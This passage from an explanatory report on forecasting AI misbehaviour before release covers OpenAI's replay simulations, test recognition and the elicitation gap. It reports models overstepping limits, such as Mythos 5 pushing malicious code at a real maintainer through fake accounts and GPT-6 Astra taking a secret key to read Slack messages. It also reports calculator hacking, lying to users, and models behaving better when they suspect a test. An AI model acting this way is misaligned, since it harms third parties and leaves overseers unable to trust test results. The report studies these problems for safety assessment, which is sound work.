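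The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. Its error factor was smaller than that of the carried-over rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The team attributes this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters less when the change in a rate is large.

### When did OpenAI make the GPT-5.4 forecasts?

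The team publicly registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the team couldn't have adjusted the April forecasts to fit them.

After seeing the results, the team found that it had calculated the adversarial-prompt forecasts incorrectly and had copied GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made the simulation look better than it was. The table gives the results at each stage, with the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower loss.

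| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, improved simulation | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts were available for the release decision, and they didn't beat either alternative at the usual 5% threshold. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, but they don't show what OpenAI knew when it released the model. The team made the corrections behind the final p-value of 0.047 after seeing the outcomes, so it says the result shouldn't count as confirmation. It made all the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

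### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a drop of about 85%, but the rate tripled.

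There are two possible reasons for such a miss. The simulated environment may differ from the real product, for instance because a tool works differently, or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two, the team waited until after release and replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

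r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of changing the mix of conversations while the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The right-hand bracket measures the effect of changing the environment while the model and the mix stay the same.

The team found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking miss, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its software for generating replies and ChatGPT's, which it says it has since fixed.

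The two errors can also cancel out. If the simulated environment halves the rate of a failure, and the new mix of conversations also halves it in real use, the forecast will match the real rate. A developer that fixed only the environment would make its forecast worse.

A developer can't calculate this split before release, because it needs conversations with the new model. It can, however, replay the old model's conversations with the old model and compare the result with that model's known rate. The published figures for harassment show how this could help. The simulation put GPT-5.2 at 37.6 per 100,000 replies, when its real rate was 56.0. Increasing the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives

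36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6 ≈ 54

which is closer to the real rate of 63.4. Of the nine content categories for which the study gives the necessary rates, this correction would have clearly improved the forecast in four and clearly worsened it in two. A known bias in the last simulation is therefore some guide to the next one, but the developer still needs a margin for error. The EU Code asks providers to take the past accuracy of their assessments into account when they set that margin, and a record of forecasts like these would give them something to base it on.

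Conversations also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt (ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model). The team concludes that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March 2026 and might have been different in another fortnight.

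### Can replays reveal failures nobody has listed?

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team says its audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. The new model produced the behaviour when it answered the old model's conversations, so those conversations didn't need to contain it already. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. It was fairly common, so finding it is limited evidence that the audit would catch something subtler.

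After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited a sample of about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. A sample that large gives some evidence about common misbehaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. But this assumes that the audit finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

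Real conversations also include users' reactions to the model's replies, which a simulation lacks if it stops after one reply. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, which predates the study, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to find unknown failures from these reactions. For example, a user may come back to complain if ChatGPT recommends a museum that closed years ago.

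### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files and services may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

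The OpenAI team therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. For example, when an agent tries to read the last 20 lines of a server's error log, the second model writes plausible lines, and the agent continues as if they were real.

The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5, then unreleased, repeated the last part of each task. The simulator had four aids:

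- the original conversation, so that an identical request could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

To check how realistic the simulated runs were, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated run of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% when it had all four. If the runs were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

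The result shows that one judge model couldn't tell the runs apart, but this doesn't establish that the new model behaves as it would in real use. The team had also tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, though it improved the judge's instructions too. OpenAI got more direct evidence by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. It reports that the resulting rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

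The original conversation is also less useful when the new model takes a different approach. If the old agent never opened the error log, the simulator has no record of its contents and has to make them up. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable when a model works in new ways, which is also when a developer has the most to learn from testing it.

### How OpenAI has used the forecasts

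OpenAI first tried the method as part of a release with GPT-5.4. It says in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, that it used the estimates mainly to check for serious deterioration and would have investigated further if it had found any. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, leaving 46.6 violations per 100,000. It expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate left out its other safeguards. The later study found a rate of 63.4 per 100,000, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

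OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges "significant biases" in some estimates. Replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself had not reproduced that model's real rates. The apparent change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 therefore depends on whether the comparison uses GPT-5.4's real rate or its simulated one. The blogger thezvi noticed this in OpenAI's deception figures and discussed it in *GPT 5.5*. Some kinds of deception increased and others decreased, but to thezvi the overall result looked like "a wash" when compared with GPT-5.4's simulated rates.

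Comparing two simulated rates is usually better, because both contain much of the same error. The study predicted the direction of change this way. This comparison doesn't help a developer that needs to know whether the new model's actual rate is below a fixed limit, because the new model's simulated rate still contains the shared error.

The simulation pointed to problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after the study appeared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model got around restrictions, took actions users had not approved and sometimes lied to them, all far more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI disclosed that the rates were higher than in earlier deployments, but said the absolute number remained low. It released the model anyway, which shows that developers still have to decide how much of a predicted problem is acceptable.

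OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and with GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one run, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

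The difference is a 53% reduction in severe flags. If we treat the flags as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The interval doesn't account for errors in the simulation. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated run as the real one in 42.6% of comparisons, which suggests that the imitation was noticeable in some cases. The possibility of a test also came up more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company and says it doesn't directly measure safety for outside customers, who use the model differently.

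### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

OpenAI can't share its users' private conversations with outside researchers, so the team repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test forecasts of rare failures. WildChat contains chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access.

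The average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor using it would do better than guessing but would still be wrong in about one comparison in three.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where public data falls short, using five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. However, WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were more than a year older than the model.

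The forecasts were much worse for six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories, but this is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. Some gap is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

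Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone, roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, but the similar rankings don't show which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although switching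 to a different OpenAI judge barely changed the order.

Public conversations give an outside group realistic prompts, but the group would also need access to the model to assess it before release.

### What replayed conversations leave out

The ChatGPT study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's API, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. Some of these groups may use the models for more sensitive work. For example, the sample would not include a conversation in which someone uploads a contract and asks whether to sign it. The forecasts therefore apply only to the kinds of conversations that remained. The check after release has the same exclusions, so it can't reveal errors for the excluded users and conversations.

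Rare catastrophes are also likely to be missing from replayed conversations. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A product that sends a billion replies could produce 5,000 failures at that rate. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The team suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, a method for finding conversations that are especially useful for safety tests, and it continues to recommend red-teaming and targeted tests for rare harms.

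New abilities create a different problem, which replaying more old conversations won't solve. If a developer lets its chatbot make bank transfers for the first time, a replay will contain no requests for them, because nobody asked the old model to move money. The team warns that its results for the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

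Finally, the forecast and the check after release use the same graders, so the check can't detect the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half the harassment, the developer may forecast 10 cases per 100,000 replies, count 10 after release, and conclude that the forecast was accurate when the real rate is 20. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor for coding agents flagged 97.6% of the severe cases in a set of 21 real transcripts and 69% of the borderline cases in another set of 63. When the researchers removed the description of a kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated less than half of the severe cases of that kind as severe.

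Many of the graders for deception also rely on the model's written reasoning. For instance, to establish that a model presented an invented fact as true, the grader looks for signs in the reasoning that the model knew the fact was false. If a future model stops writing such thoughts down or learns to disguise them, the forecast and observed rates of deception could both fall even though the model deceives users just as often.

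## What can be concluded when a model recognises a test?

Recognising a test makes a model's result inaccurate only if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use. Suppose a bookkeeping agent occasionally alters an old invoice to make the accounts balance. It may correctly identify a transcript as a test when asked, or write unprompted during a task that the company looks made up. Neither affects the result if the agent still treats invoices as it would in real use. The result becomes inaccurate if the agent leaves the invoice alone because it thinks somebody is checking.

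Let t be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and u the share of real sessions in which it does. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test, and b the rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike,

rate in test = t × a + (1 − t) × b

rate in use = u × a + (1 − u) × b

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

error = (t − u) × (a − b)

Suppose the agent suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real sessions. If it alters an invoice 0.2% of the time when suspicious and 2% of the time otherwise, the overall rate will be 0.56% in testing and 1.91% in real use, which is more than three times as high.

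Asking a model whether a transcript is a test and counting the suspicions it voices both give rough estimates of t and u. A model may recognise a test when asked even if it didn't consider the possibility during the task, or it may have considered it without writing that down. Neither method provides any information about a − b, which can be positive or negative. A model that thinks someone is judging its conduct may behave better than usual. One that thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt may behave worse, in which case the test overstates the risk.

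### Measurements on GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. The researchers gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. A monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the work.

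| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced suspicion of an alignment test | Reasoning about graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
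| SWE-Bench, public coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every conventional test, but it voiced suspicion in between none and about a quarter of runs, depending on the test. A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this ability. The zero rates for mathematics and coding are less surprising given that the monitor searched only for suspicion of an alignment test.

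Recognising a test can also be harmless. The classifier relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model that recognises a mathematics exam has no evident reason to answer differently, except to hide its abilities, which is the kind of deception that the EU Code tells providers to guard against. Some of the 5.38% of real conversations that the classifier got wrong resembled tests, since users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

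OpenAI also had the monitors judge whether this reasoning affected the model's decisions. The monitors reported an effect more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is closer to measuring a change in behaviour, but the monitors were still judging from what the model wrote. Nobody compared what the model did with what it would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

The figures show how large a conventional test's error could be. If suspicion halves a failure rate of 50 per 100,000, and the model suspects a test as often as the classifier identifies one, a conventional test will miss nearly half of the failures. With replayed conversations, t and u differ by only 0.26 percentage points, so the error is less than 0.1 per 100,000.

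### What developers report about newer models

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and quoted its comment to researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

The number of remarks a model makes about being tested can rise for mundane reasons. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic traced the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. The model's reasoning about tests had changed much less.

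In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized", so it added more detailed measurements. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

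This measures changed behaviour more directly than a count of remarks does, but the score doesn't show which way the choice went. The bookkeeping agent might have left alone an invoice it would otherwise have altered, or merely explained its work more fully. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell how large a correction the 43% calls for. Anthropic says that the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because it suspects tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, reports more signs that the model recognised it was in an evaluation.

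### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

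The institute deliberately left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters, and the task was to break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. These figures can't be applied to customers, since the conditions don't reflect commercial use, according to a statement from the institute reported in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The missing filters are a smaller difference than they seem, though, because the organisations that Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 also get it without the filters built into the public version, Fable 5.

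Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. The institute was at first unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the targeting was an honest mistake, giving the model better information should have stopped it.

### What did the replay change?

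The institute's researchers tested that idea by rerunning the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet.

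They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times for every even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

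With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 runs, which puts the underlying rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. Adding a section that told the model not to attack worked much better, though the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

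Each run began with an attack already under way, so these percentages show whether the model stops an attack, not how often it would start one. They also undermine the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information, since giving it more information changed what it said about the target but not how often it attacked.

Part of the reason is that the models often didn't consider the question. Among the models that attacked in the replay, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot. Human programmers use such assistants all the time, so the file is about as likely to appear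 whether the maintainer is a person or a bot.

The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model finish its task. They call this "motivated reasoning". Weaker Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finished tasks more than sound inferences, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

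The replay was a simulation, and Mythos 5 may have noticed, in which case it was right to think that nobody could get hurt. This weakens the replay somewhat as evidence, but in the original incident the maintainer was real and the model attacked anyway. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct, while Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. For three of the five, the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would harm anyone.

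### Have newer Claude models improved?

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for the older Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

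Mythos 5 said it suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs but, when asked afterwards, identified the exercise's purpose in 45%. The newer Claude models did both far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

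The reasons models gave for not attacking offer slight evidence of how they would behave outside the test. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5, which like Opus 5.5 made no attacks, mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account, so its result is weak evidence of what it would do without those obstacles. But a model that suspects a moral test might well write about harm, so citing harm doesn't prove that it would act on that concern elsewhere.

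An assessor can allow for this by discounting the runs in which the model may have been on its best behaviour. Opus 5.5 had no attacks in 300 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% if the runs are independent. If it suspected a test in a share t of them, and would have behaved well in those whatever its ordinary habits, only the remaining runs are informative, and the bound becomes

3 / [n × (1 − t)]

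If t were 90%, the bound would rise to about 10%. The institute ran each of the 100 scenarios three times. If the repeats added no information, only ten informative runs would remain, and the exact bound would be about 26%. This calculation is pessimistic, but it shows how much weaker the evidence from a clean record becomes when a model suspects most of its tests.

### Does misbehaviour count if the model thinks nothing is real?

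GPT-6 Astra's 32% is difficult to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. A developer could argue that attacking an imaginary person is no evidence of how the model treats real people.

The institute recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because the attacks broke the limits of the assigned task whether or not the target existed, and because models sometimes describe real situations as simulated. It notes that OpenAI found reasoning of that kind in 0.76% of its internal sessions with an AI model.

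A model can also be told that a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Given what they had been told, the models could reasonably believe that the systems they broke into were simulated.

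The recommendation is sound but limited. An attack in a recognised simulation shows that the model will ignore its instructions under some conditions that also occur in use, but not how often it will do so. Multiplying GPT-6 Astra's 32% by the number of customers would probably overstate the risk, so it is better to treat the behaviour as established and give a wide range for its rate.

### More realistic tests

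If a model can't tell tests from use, t and u are equal and the error disappears, regardless of how the model would behave if it could tell them apart. The replayed conversations came close to meeting this condition for GPT-5.2.

That result may not last, because a stronger model can notice flaws that a weaker one misses. In the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated in 24% of runs, and most other models did so in under 10%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs in the same kind of environment. A developer therefore has to measure recognition again for each model. It should also use the strongest classifier available, because a poor one will make tests and real use look alike even when they differ.

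Realistic tests are also easiest to build when the stakes are lowest. Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do serious harm, and if a tester adds one, the scenario may look contrived again. The most realistic setting for a hacking test is the open internet, and the institute's test affected strangers because it ran there.

If a model thinks it is being tested as often in real use as in tests, an assessor needs no extra allowance for this in the kinds of conversation compared. The assessor should keep the wider bound for dangerous situations that the realistic set leaves out.

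### Adding and removing the signs of a test

A developer can estimate a − b by giving a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. For the bookkeeping agent, one version of each task might mention an audit exercise. If the agent alters 4% of invoices without the mention and 1% with it, the mention evidently affects its behaviour.

It would be a mistake to take 4% as the rate in real use, because the agent may suspect the plain version too. Suppose it does so in 60% of plain runs and 90% of marked ones. The formula for the error applies to any two conditions, so

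(0.9 − 0.6) × (a − b) = 1% − 4%

which makes a − b equal to −10 percentage points. Putting this back into the formula for the test rate gives a = 0 and b = 10%. If the agent suspects a test in 5% of real sessions, it will alter 9.5% of invoices in use, more than twice the rate in the plain version.

In the extreme case, the agent recognises both versions as tests every time. The comparison then shows no difference, and the developer may wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect.

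The calculation also assumes that the added signs affect behaviour only by making the model suspicious, but real edits often affect it in other ways too. When the UK researchers told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person, they changed the moral stakes as well as how likely a test seemed, and when they told it not to attack, they gave it a new instruction. Sorting finished runs by whether the model voiced a suspicion gives even weaker evidence, because the most extreme scenarios may cause both suspicion and good behaviour. The UK team noticed that Opus 5.5 tended to hold back when it suspected an alignment test, but that observation can't show whether the suspicion or the scenario caused the restraint.

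The answer depends heavily on the two suspicion rates, which nobody can measure well. An assessor should therefore run the calculation twice, once with the rates at which the model voices suspicion and once with the rates at which it recognises a test when asked. Unless there is good reason to trust one pair of rates over the other, the estimate should be a range that includes the worse result.

### Suppressing the internal sign of a test

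Researchers can also intervene inside the model. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, h. By comparing the activity on tests with that on ordinary conversations, they look for a direction v (a list of the same length, scaled to length 1) along which the two differ. While the model works on a test, they subtract some or all of the activity in that direction:

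h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along v. If the bookkeeping agent then alters more invoices, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic has used this method because it can reach suspicions that a model never voices. In Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), suppressing such suspicions made behaviour slightly worse. In the later Opus 4.7, it increased deception more than it had in earlier models. In both cases, the ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat better than it was.

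The direction removed to suppress test recognition may also encode something else, such as caution. If so, removing it will make the model reckless for reasons unrelated to recognition, and the developer will overestimate the effect of recognition. Subtracting random directions of the same size shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all, but not whether the original direction mixes two concepts. The developer could also underestimate the effect, because the model may represent the test in several places. Unchanged behaviour after removing one direction therefore doesn't prove that recognition is harmless. Suppression might even improve behaviour if the model had treated the test as a harmless simulation.

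Suppose the agent alters invoices in 0.5% of ordinary test runs, 1.5% of runs with the test-recognition direction suppressed, and 0.6% of runs with random directions removed. Removing random directions adds only 0.1 percentage points, so disturbing the model's activity explains little of the rise to 1.5%, and the estimate for real use should be at least that high. It should be higher if a classifier can still tell tests from real sessions using the model's remaining activity, because the suppression was then incomplete.

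## How do assessors allow for users and attackers who differ from the testers?

Test teams usually have a few weeks to find out how much a model can do, while users and attackers can keep improving their prompts and tools for months or years after release. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it can do for someone who uses it well. A model that deliberately underperforms would widen the gap, but there is usually a gap even without this.

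Some people will also get less out of a model than the testers did, so an assessor may have to adjust the same test result up for a skilled attacker and down for a novice.

### How large is the elicitation gap?

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found that the elicitation method changed results on certain agentic tasks much more than the model version did, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AISI, estimates that good elicitation improves results about as much as training a model with five to twenty times as much computation.

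In a controlled experiment on scaffolding, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same questions in each of three scaffolds. The questions required web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were a simple loop of thinking and acting, a version that wrote a plan first, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

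Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but this didn't hold consistently. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. A developer therefore can't apply the gap it measured on one model to the next, or assume that the gap will shrink as models improve.

### Plotting scores against effort

Assessors can estimate the gap by running the same test with increasing amounts of computation and checking whether the score is still rising at the end. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this with six models on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count.

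The benefit of a larger token budget varied greatly by subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems and the gain differed widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points.

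To judge whether a curve has levelled off, they calculate its slope at the largest budget, T, from the score y at that budget and at half of it:

slope = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. The developer worried about the hotel's booking system might find that its new model solves 72% of the hacking puzzles with 5 million tokens and 75% (30 of 40) with 10 million. The slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. If the trend continued, an intruder who used 100 million tokens could get the model to solve about 85%, or 34 puzzles.

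McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one point as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off. None of the ten models tested on their set of hacking puzzles had a slope that low at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it might rise again with a different scaffold.

A low cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. This can greatly distort a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at an 80% chance of success. The larger budget also made the recent trend in these horizons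 about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from it.

The problem is fairly new, because many earlier hacking agents got stuck quickly and gained little from extra tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular found that, since November 2025, frontier models have been able to make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

Putting more effort into a test doesn't always make it more realistic. McFadyen and colleagues had each model answer questions repeatedly, both with and without telling it after each answer whether it was correct, and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An intruder finds out at once whether a password works, so testing with feedback is reasonable for hacking. A patient who receives five different diagnoses can't immediately tell which,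 if any, is correct, so the same scoring would overstate how well the model serves patients.

The lower end of the curve also shows what someone with little money could do. AISI matches its elicitation to types of attacker that differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. This resembles the EU Code's duty to match elicitation to the people likely to misuse a model. It also makes NIST's advice to account for a red team's smaller resources more concrete, at least for the part of the gap that money can close.

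### Finding false failures in the logs

Failing a test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability if a tool crashed, the grader was wrong or the model refused to try. Assessors look for such cases in the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent read, wrote and did. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that AISI's tests generate thousands of these logs, each dozens of pages long, so researchers use language models to help read them.

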